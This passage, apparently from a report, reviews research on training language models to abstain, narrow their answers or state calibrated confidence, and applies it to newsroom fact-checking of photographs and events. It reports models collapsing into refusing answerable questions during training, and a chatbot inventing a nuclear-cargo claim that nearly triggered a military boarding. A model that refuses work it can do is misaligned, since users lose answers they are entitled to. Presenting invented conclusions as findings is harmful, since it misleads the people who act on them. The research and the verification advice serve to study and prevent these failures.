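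In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had each model answer every training question once and sorted the questions by whether its answer was right. They then trained the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In another version, they asked each question ten times and marked the half of the questions whose answers varied most as unsure.

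The results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On subjects outside the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 77 in one test, compared with 64 after ordinary training. The smaller LLaMA-7B scored 75, compared with 78 after ordinary training.

Training a model on labels to be cautious can also make it too cautious on other kinds of questions. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) used R-Tuning on Llama 3 8B and counted every unsure answer as an abstention. The model's accuracy fell from 49% to about 41% on the kind of question it had trained on, and from 68% to 26% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

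An and Xu's alternative scores each answer separately. The model writes ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It earns a point for "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with that answer, and for "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer to earn the points for agreement. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 62% with this method.

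### When abstaining pays

Reinforcement learning can do without labels for what the model knows. The developer rewards right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, and the model learns from the results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns *a*. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so abstaining pays when

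p < (1 + a)/2

If an abstention earns nothing, the threshold is 50%. A reward of 0.3 for abstaining raises it to 65%, and a reward of −0.25 lowers it to 37.5%.

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and the algorithm calculates the *advantage* of each:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

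Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives the advantages in some groups of eight replies, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

| Replies in the group | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.73 | −1.60 | −0.44 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
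| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 8 abstentions | – | – | 0 |

In the second row, the average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so each abstention has an advantage of 0.25/0.83 = 0.30. Training makes abstaining more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

With binary rewards, the model would learn nothing from the third group, because all eight replies would get the same reward. In the second group, an abstention would have the same negative advantage as an error. This helps explain why Shi and colleagues saw refusals disappear after training on solvable problems.

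### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. In some runs the models also received documents retrieved by a search. The table gives averages over the four tests, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Model (right / wrong / abstained) | Before training | Binary rewards | Three rewards |
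|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8% | 52 / 48 / 0% | 44 / 19 / 37% |
| Llama, from memory | 32 / 53 / 15% | 37 / 63 / 0% | 31 / 21 / 49% |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15% | 48 / 50 / 2% | 38 / 15 / 48% |
| Qwen, from memory | 23 / 61 / 16% | 29 / 71 / 1% | 19 / 13 / 69% |

The three rewards cut errors by around two thirds or more. When given documents, Llama also gave more right answers than before training, though fewer than with binary rewards. When answering from memory, Qwen gave about a fifth fewer right answers than before training and abstained on more than two thirds of the questions.

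Llama's abstentions were mostly appropriate. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. The version trained with binary rewards was wrong on nearly all of these questions.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This slightly worsened the results. They suggest that the labels went out of date because the model's ability to answer changed during training while the labels stayed fixed.

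They then varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG with documents. With a reward of −0.5 it got 58% right and 27% wrong, with 0 it got 57% right and 19% wrong, and with 0.5 it got about 51% right and 16% wrong. They concluded that 0 was best, but they compared the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also scores an abstention as 0. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead, the model trained with 0.5 would score highest. A developer should therefore decide how heavily to penalize errors before choosing the reward.

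### A small change in the reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with four rewards for abstaining. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The thresholds below come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
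|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The formula predicts the zeros in the first row. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so abstaining can never be better than answering.

Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions is more worrying, because it behaved as if it were making one decision about the whole exam instead of one for each question. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 47% of the questions right, so it would average −0.06 points per question if it answered everything. Qwen got 67.5% right and would average 0.35. Granite abstained on most questions only when the reward for abstaining was higher than its −0.06 average, and none of the rewards was higher than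 Qwen's 0.35.

Qwen's results also look better than they are. Before any training, it got 65% right and 27% wrong when offered the fifth option. Training with a reward of 0 left the errors at 27% and reduced the right answers to 56%. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but that run showed no benefit from training.

### KARL and TIAR

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for easy and hard questions. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward depend on whether any reply in the group is right. If at least one is, the algorithm treats the question as one the model can answer, and an abstention loses a point, as an error does. If no reply is right, an abstention earns a point.

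Training had two stages. In the first, half of the questions had binary rewards, to encourage the model to use what it knows. In the second, all questions had the new reward, which turned many of the remaining errors into abstentions. The 19,200 training questions came from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The table gives results on other questions from that set.

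| Training (right / wrong / abstained) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6% | 23 / 45 / 33% |
| Binary rewards | 56 / 44 / 0% | 37 / 63 / 0% |
| Three fixed rewards | 35 / 12 / 54% | 12 / 5 / 83% |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41% | 26 / 24 / 50% |

KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed rewards, but also more wrong ones. If each error loses one point, KARL scores slightly higher than the fixed rewards for Llama and lower for Qwen. If each error loses three points, the fixed rewards score higher for both models. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a combined reliability score that penalises abstentions more.

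The extra errors may come from how KARL measures what a model knows. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer, there is a 57% chance that at least one guess in a group of eight is right, and the model then loses a point for every abstention. This would be a problem for photographs, where a model can easily guess the right country now and then without recognising anything.

Caution learned through KARL transferred to new subjects much better than caution learned from labels. On multiple-choice science questions, which neither model had been trained on, Llama trained with R-Tuning got 10% right and abstained on 88%. Llama trained with KARL got 80% right and 11% wrong, and abstained on 9%.

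*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to the system of three fixed rewards. It calculates the usual advantages, then adds 1 − 2r to the advantage of each abstention, where r is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. In the group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, r is 1/3, so an abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. Adding the same amount to the abstention's reward instead would raise the group's average reward and so lower a right answer's advantage from 1.51 to 1.35.

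The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. On maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information, Llama trained with TIAR declined 64% of the unanswerable problems and got 92% of the answerable ones right. Llama trained with the fixed rewards declined 66% of the unanswerable problems and got 90% of the answerable ones right. Both versions declined only 47% of questions with a false premise, which they should also have declined.

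TIAR is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is weak. It beat the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 test sets, using a measure that combines missed and needless abstentions. Chance alone would produce at least 17 wins about a third of the time, and the results come from a single training run.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also require the model to answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

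reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted part is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts.

A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 points on average. If it reports 90% confidence, it averages −0.27. For any probability p of being right, the model gets its highest average score, p², by reporting p as its confidence. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

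A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but a model trained on it could learn to give absurd answers instead of its best guess. A guess with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 points, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for binary rewards. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. The gap was still large on six other test sets, at 21 points, compared with 46 for binary rewards.

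For event reports, a newsroom could use this method to set a separate confidence threshold for each field without retraining the model. But the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69, slightly below the range that Yona and colleagues consider too weak for a model to abstain without withholding many correct answers. On unfamiliar subjects, a stated confidence of 95% could also be far from the actual share of correct answers.

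### Why a model can learn to refuse everything

Gao and colleagues call Granite's kind of failure the "abstention trap". When they trained Llama with the three fixed rewards on small batches of 64, it was soon abstaining on every question. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and all of these groups push the model towards abstaining. Once Llama abstained on every question, every group matched the last row of the table of advantages, so the model could learn nothing more from training.

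Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the usual safeguard doesn't help. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull a model that refuses too much back towards answering. Let A be the probability that the model answers. The push from the rewards and the pull from this safeguard both contain the factor

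A(1 − A)

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. The safeguard is therefore weak when the model rarely answers, which is when it is needed.

Their analysis identifies three conditions for the collapse. Answering everything must lose points on average, the model must be able to abstain during training, and its decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters, so that what it learns from hard questions also affects its decisions on easy ones.

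Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5. Answering everything scores about −1.5 points per question, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy half would score 0.23. As the model drifts towards refusing everything, its average reward rises from −1.5 to 0, so a developer who watches only the average reward will think that training is going well.

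Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty also stops mattering under GRPO. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. Every penalty then works like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set it at 82%.

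Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so it still knew nearly all the answers. In a control run, they removed the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

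A 7B version also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for around 6,000 steps, then recovered on many of the questions.

The researchers fix this by removing abstention from training. The model always answers and gives its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score. The system uses a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain only after training, when people use it. The researchers give correctness twice the weight that Damani and colleagues did, because with equal weights a model that is almost never right has almost no incentive to improve. With this method, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they have not shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

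The first condition may also explain why Wei and colleagues avoided a collapse with the same rewards that failed in KARL's tests. Wei and colleagues' Llama, when given documents, started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones, while Gao and colleagues' Llama started with 39% right and 55% wrong. A developer training a model on photographs it mostly cannot identify should therefore first calculate the reward for answering everything, then track how often the model answers when it can identify the picture.

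### When refusals stay rare

Reinforcement learning can only encourage replies that the model produces. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite competition maths problems and the option to abstain, it abstained on 0.03% of them. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. Training improved its maths, but there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce.

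KARL fails in the same way if the first stage uses only binary rewards. Llama stopped abstaining in that stage and never started again, even though the second stage would have rewarded abstaining. It ended with 56% right, 45% wrong and no abstentions.

One remedy is to train the model on supervised examples before using reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues did this after replacing a random 30% of the correct answers in the examples with "I don't know". Granite then abstained on 39% of the maths problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right ones per 100 problems.

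Labels based on the model's own mistakes did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers blame the number of "I don't know" labels, which made up about 60% of the answers after the supervised stage. A developer might do better with a few "I don't know" examples, all on questions the model repeatedly gets wrong.

### Training for granularity

When a model abstains, it also withholds whatever it would have gotten right, which can be a lot. Shortening Ministral 3 3B's dates to the year, as described earlier, raised the share that were right from 38% to 75%, because many of the wrong dates had the right year.

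Ellinger and Groh trained models to give only details that they produce consistently. For each question about when or where a famous person was born or died, the model generates 20 answers. The training target is the most specific value that at least 16 of them share. If there is no such value, the target is "I don't know".

In the earlier flood example, only 7 of the 20 answers named Valencia, but 17 agreed on Spain, so the target would be "Spain". The method never checks whether Spain is right. After training, the model needs to generate only one answer per question, whereas DRAG needs 20.

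Agreement is harder to measure for questions such as who founded an organisation, so for these the researchers tested whether the model could recognise the correct answer. They used GRANOLA's lists of correct answers, which run from a specific name to broader descriptions. At each level, the model had to give the correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones, for three wordings of the question. The researchers worked from the broadest level towards the most specific and kept the last answer before the model first failed.

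The table compares the models before and after training. Accuracy counts an answer as right if it is correct but less specific. The score is the information-based one described earlier.

| Model | Dates: accuracy | Dates: score | Places: accuracy | Places: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 31% → 48% | −0.34 → 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 44% → 32% | −0.12 → 0.05 |
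| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 40% → 65% | −0.19 → 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 59% → 61% | 0.19 → 0.17 |

Shortening every date to the year gave Ministral a score of 0.15, half of what training achieved. The trained model could still give a full date when it knew one, such as Judy Garland's birthday. For Gemma, shortening every date was better, with a score of 0.30.

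The method also makes some wrong answers sound more careful by making them less specific. Gemma originally gave the chemist Harold Urey's date of birth as January 29, 1898. All 20 samples agreed on the year, so the trained model answered "1898", but Urey was born in 1893.

### Why the largest model got worse

Gemma did worst on types of question that the researchers had left out of training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but its original answer was better than its new one 47% of the time and worse 14% of the time when Ellinger and Groh ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original answer was better, Gemma had abstained before training and answered wrongly afterward.

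The threshold of 16 out of 20 may be too low for Gemma. On questions set aside for choosing the threshold, Gemma's targets for dates scored 0.26 at 16 and 0.36 when all 20 answers had to agree. The researchers didn't retrain the model with a stricter threshold, so how it would change the model's behaviour is unknown.

The training examples may also have contributed. In the recognition test, the researchers dropped questions on which the model failed at every level instead of labelling them "I don't know". Gemma was therefore trained only to answer questions about founders, creators and performers, never to abstain, and this tendency may have carried over to questions about authors and spouses. Adding some abstentions to the training examples would be an easy way to test this.

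### InFact

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model gives a less specific answer than it could, such as "the United States" for Barack Obama's birthplace when it could answer "Honolulu". In the first stage of training, the target is a more specific answer if the model's answer was correct but broad, and "I don't know" if it was wrong. In the second stage, the most specific correct answer earns 1 point, the next level earns 1/√2 (about 0.71), and the third earns 1/√3 (about 0.58). Abstentions earn 0 and errors lose 1 point.

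The training used 3,000 questions. Two thirds of them ask for lists, and a more informative answer to those is a more complete one. On the GRANOLA test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and its informativeness score from 53 to 64, so asking for more detail didn't make the model less accurate on that test.

The first stage is still risky for photographs. If a model answers "Iran" to the Minab picture, the next target might be the province and eventually the town, even if the picture shows neither. The label comes from what the annotator knows, which is the mistake R-Tuning tried to avoid. Ellinger and Groh train only on details that the model has already produced consistently or recognised.

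The second stage is much safer. In the flood example, "Spain" would be a third-level answer and would have an expected reward of 0.85 × 0.58 − 0.15 = 0.34, compared with −0.30 for "Valencia". A developer could use these rewards without the first stage but would need their own check for a collapse into refusals.

### Choosing between the two

A developer can tell from a model's errors which kind of training it needs. If shortening its answers to the year or country makes many of them right, as it did for Ministral, granularity training could help. If the shortened answers are still wrong, the model needs to abstain more. In the newsroom's invented test, eight wrong towns were in the right country, so coarser answers would have been correct. For most of the 18 wrong places given for unidentifiable or fabricated pictures, the model should have abstained.

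When asked about a culprit, a model should learn to abstain rather than give a broader answer, since a broader accusation can be worse than a specific one. Developers whose model already abstains well should be careful, because Gemma's results show that training a model to give partial answers can undo this. They should count lost abstentions separately and include "I don't know" examples for every type of question.

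Neither kind of training has been shown to work on news events. None of these studies used photographs, and their questions mostly concern people and facts that could have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Given a picture of a recent event, a model might wrongly name the same famous earthquake in all 20 samples because the scene resembles it. Ellinger and Groh's method would then train the model to name the wrong country more confidently.

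A developer could test this by training one copy of a model to abstain and another to give less specific answers, using older news photographs whose locations are known. The developer would then show both copies unpublished pictures of events from after their training data ended, including some whose locations can't be identified. Comparing how often the copies and the original model name a wrong place or abstain needlessly would show whether the trained behavior carries over to new events. A model that searches the web would need a further test because it must also learn to abstain when the pages it finds are unreliable.

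## Handling unidentified events in search and reporting systems

A model that can search the web can look up an event that happened after its training data ended. It still has to detect when a search has failed, which is hard because search tools nearly always return something.

### Why search does not remove the problem

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, describe a typical search tool for research. A program splits a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into passages of 100 words and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the query, then compares the query q with each passage d:

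similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The tool returns the five passages with the highest similarity, even if that similarity is low. If someone asked it about the 2026 strike on the school in Minab, it would return five passages from 2018 or earlier, probably about other attacks or about Minab itself. An agent that treats search results as answers would then have five sources for the wrong event.

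Requiring a minimum similarity to the query would remove irrelevant passages but not passages about similar events. A long article about an older earthquake in the same province can resemble a query about a new earthquake more closely than a two-line report of the new one does.

Live web searches can also mislead, because false reports often appear before correct ones, as they did after the Kirk shooting. Counting the pages that make a claim doesn't help much, since ten pages may all have copied one post.

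In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents answer without adequate evidence. They tested agents based on Qwen2.5 7B on seven sets of factual questions and had GPT-4.1-mini label the search results. Evidence counted as good if it was both clear and sufficient to answer the question.

| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Gave no answer despite good evidence |
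|---|---|---|
| No search training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, compared with 8.4% without it. Most answers were wrong even when the agent had the evidence it needed, so a link to a relevant page doesn't prove that the answer follows from the page.

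Shao and colleagues also found that repeating a query rarely led to better evidence, while refining it or asking a follow-up question often did. An agent should try at least one different search before it reports a place as unidentified.

### Teaching a search agent to give up

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and to reply "not enough information" when it could not find an answer. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, so answering scores higher on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is higher than the reward for refusing. A refusal reward of 0.05 should therefore discourage only guesses with less than a 5% chance of being right. But with that reward, an agent that began reinforcement learning without any supervised examples refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

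This looks like the abstention trap described earlier. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search gets most answers wrong, so GRPO reinforces refusals even if their reward is very small.

Starting with 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model prevented the collapse. Even a refusal reward of 0.80 then led to refusals on only 44.1% of questions.

The researchers' remedy is to make the reward depend on the question. They first estimate p, the probability that an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and count anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The starting reward for refusing is

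1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes refusing less attractive:

| Chance of a right answer | Refusal reward, γ = 1 | Refusal reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

During training, the program lowers this reward if the agent refuses more often than estimated, and raises it if the agent refuses less often. If the agent drifts towards refusing everything, it soon loses points for refusing. With γ at 0.2, the agent without supervised examples no longer collapsed. It got 46% of the questions right and refused 25%.

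The next table gives results for agents that did start with supervised examples. The wrong answers are calculated as the remainder.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Fixed, 0.20 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Fixed, 0.60 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 46% | 16% | 38% |

At a moderate level of caution, the adaptive reward is clearly better than the fixed one, with four more right answers per hundred and about the same number of errors. At a high level of caution, the two are practically tied, since right answers minus wrong answers is 30 for both. Zhang and colleagues prefer a γ of 0.2, but they chose it with a score that treats a refusal as a missed answer. A newsroom that worries more about errors than missing answers would choose a higher γ and gain less from the method.

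The agent also learned in an easier environment than breaking news. Wikipedia may lack an answer, but it seldom contains false captions written hours earlier. The researchers warn that their agent may refuse more often on subjects where models are weak, such as minority cultures and less common languages. For news, that could mean more refusals about events in places that already get little coverage, which is another reason to offer the province or country when the town is unknown.

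### Evidence that only looks like evidence

An agent may also become bolder when it sees something that resembles evidence, even if the material can't answer the question. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested this in August with questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Twelve leading models could give a forecast with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal varied the data that came with each of 40 questions:

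| Data shown | Models gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

With the full panel, the models gave forecasts 48 percentage points more often than with no data, but their stated probabilities barely changed. The average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time (lower is better).

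The panel for a different asset was visibly wrong, so the models may simply have spotted the mismatch. A second experiment, with 24 new events, therefore used false data that the models could not detect. With a short panel, the models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time. A full panel of real data raised this to 37.6%. When Aggarwal replaced every number with a figure from another date and kept only the asset's name, the rate was 36.8%, almost the same as with real data. (The paper sometimes calls the short panel "no panel", although it did contain a price and a few indicators.)

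A further control showed that the models could read the panels. When a question had an answer in the data, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they answered nearly every time and were right 99.9% of the time.

The models differed widely from the average. In the experiment with false data, three models from Anthropic accounted for nearly all of the effect, four models never gave a forecast, and three nearly always did. These patterns also depended on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave forecasts for 45.8% of the real full panels in that experiment but for none of the unanswerable questions in another set.

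Future prices also differ from unidentified photographs because someone usually knows where a photograph was taken, and a better search might find the location. A page of map coordinates, weather data and similar-looking pictures would plausibly make a model more likely to name a town, but this is an inference.

For a reporting system, the most useful result is that models made fewer forecasts when told to decide whether a question was answerable before choosing what to do. Aggarwal found that this instruction reduced forecasts with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced them only to 47.6%.

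### Forms that demand an answer

Many reporting systems have the model fill in a form with boxes for the location, date and perpetrator. If the software requires text in every box, the model can't leave one empty.

Suppose that a model asked for a location would write "unidentified" with a probability of 60%, "Antakya" with 16% and other towns with the remaining 24%. Some software restricts the model to a list of permitted values. If the list contains only place names, the software removes "unidentified" and scales up the rest, so the probability of "Antakya" rises from 16% to 40% without any new evidence for it.

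Adding "unidentified" to the list of options is an easy improvement. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed unwarranted forecasts, and therefore left it out of the main experiment.

The form should also have space for reasoning. Aggarwal trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to decline unanswerable questions, using 540 made-up cases that mostly involved dice, coins and timers. When the reply format had space for a reason, the model gave no forecasts on the original 40 questions. When the format asked only for a decision and a probability, the training worked much less well. In most runs, the model requested pointless web searches instead of declining. In one run with slightly different training data, it gave a forecast with a real probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency prices and the weather.

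The trained models also did worse in the rigid format on questions they could answer, with accuracy falling from 89–99% to 46–78%. Aggarwal can't fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the questions, because the two question sets differed, but adding a box for "reason" to a form takes little effort.

### The Chinese ship

A completed form can also mislead the people who receive it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN reported in September that the claim was false and came from an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

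*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error spread in an episode that, according to one CNN source, "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and generated the conclusion that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

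The account is based on four people whom CNN does not name. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions.

It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot as having "made up a conclusion". AFP's version, published in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), uses the word "misidentified". Both retell CNN's story, so the type of error can't be inferred from their different wording. If the manifest listed a type of valve that has both nuclear and ordinary uses, the chatbot drew too strong a conclusion from real evidence. If nothing in the material pointed to nuclear components, it invented them. Determining which happened would require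 the analyst's question, the source material and the chatbot's reply.

The same safeguard would probably have exposed either error. If the report had had to quote the manifest line that identified the cargo, a reader could have seen that the line was missing or did not support the claim. Instead, as Schuler notes, the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

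### A status for every field

A newsroom can apply these findings by having the system complete a table before it writes any prose. Each field of the event gets a status, chosen before the value:

- **Identified:** Evidence from outside the model connects this particular picture or event to an exact value.
- **Narrowed down:** The evidence supports only a broader value, such as a country or a range of dates.
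- **Unidentified:** The evidence supports no useful value, so the field stays empty.

The system records the evidence next to the status, along with where it came from, when it appeared and why it supports the value. Neither the model's confidence nor agreement between several of its answers counts as evidence. Posts that repeat the same caption count as one source.

The software can reject any entry marked "identified" that has no source. It can't easily check whether the source supports the entry, so an editor should open every source for a place, a death toll or an accusation. The claim-by-claim editing described earlier can help find a broader value, but the editor still needs to check that value against the evidence.

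The rule for naming people should be stricter. The system should never name a suspect or a victim unless the name comes from a source that an editor can check and is willing to cite, such as a police statement, a court document or the newsroom's own reporting. A chatbot's answer never qualifies. The wording should also stay as close as possible to what the source established. If police have charged a man with an attack, the system should say that he was charged, not that he carried it out.

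The system then writes the report using only the table, which prevents a second model from adding a town or a motive while polishing the text. A final check compares every name, place, date and number in the report with the table.

Each status also needs a date, because the evidence will change. A newsroom might recheck a breaking story every hour on the first day, then daily for a week, and whenever a source publishes a correction. A field's status can go down as well as up. If the only source for a location deletes its post, the location's status should go back from "identified" to "narrowed down" or "unidentified" until someone finds better evidence.

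### From draft to final wording

Suppose a reader sends a newsroom a photograph of a collapsed bridge. All of the details in this example are invented. The model's first draft is:

"This photograph shows the bridge in Medellín, Colombia, that collapsed on 12 November 2026, killing nine people, after the contractor ignored safety warnings."

The draft also names the contractor. The newsroom's system searches for the picture and finds its earliest copy in a post from 13 November. The post gives the same town, death toll and contractor as the draft, but no source for any of them. A local newspaper reports that a bridge collapsed near Cali, a different city, but its article has no picture. The photograph shows a shop sign in Spanish and several cars with yellow number plates, which suggest Colombia.

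| Field | Evidence | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Visible in the picture | Identified | Collapsed road bridge |
| Place | Sign and number plates | Narrowed down | Probably Colombia |
| Date | Earliest copy online | Narrowed down | 13 November 2026 or earlier |
| Deaths | One unsourced post | Unidentified | – |
| Cause | One unsourced post | Unidentified | – |
| Person responsible | One unsourced post | Unidentified | – |

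A copy of a picture proves only that the event happened before the copy was made, so the bridge could have collapsed years ago even if the copy is recent. Nothing connects the newspaper's article to this picture, though using it would fill two fields at once.

The published text reads: "The photograph shows a collapsed road bridge, probably in Colombia. The earliest copy we found appeared online on 13 November 2026. We have not been able to confirm the town, when or why the bridge collapsed, or whether anyone was hurt."

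The next day, the fire service near Cali publishes its own pictures of the collapse. They show the same shop sign and crack in a pillar, and the fire service reports two injuries and no deaths. The editor marks the place, date and casualties as "identified" and updates the text: "The photograph shows a bridge near Cali, Colombia, that collapsed on 12 November, injuring two people, according to the fire service. The cause is not yet known." The editor leaves out the contractor's name because the accusation still has no source.

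Publishing the draft would have put the bridge in the wrong city, reported nine deaths that didn't happen and accused a contractor based on one post. Waiting for complete information would have left the reader without any information for a day.

### How readers respond to "unidentified"

Editors may worry that admitting ignorance will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested a similar worry in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, through experiments that included one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. That favours "between two and five people died" over "the number of deaths is somewhat uncertain".

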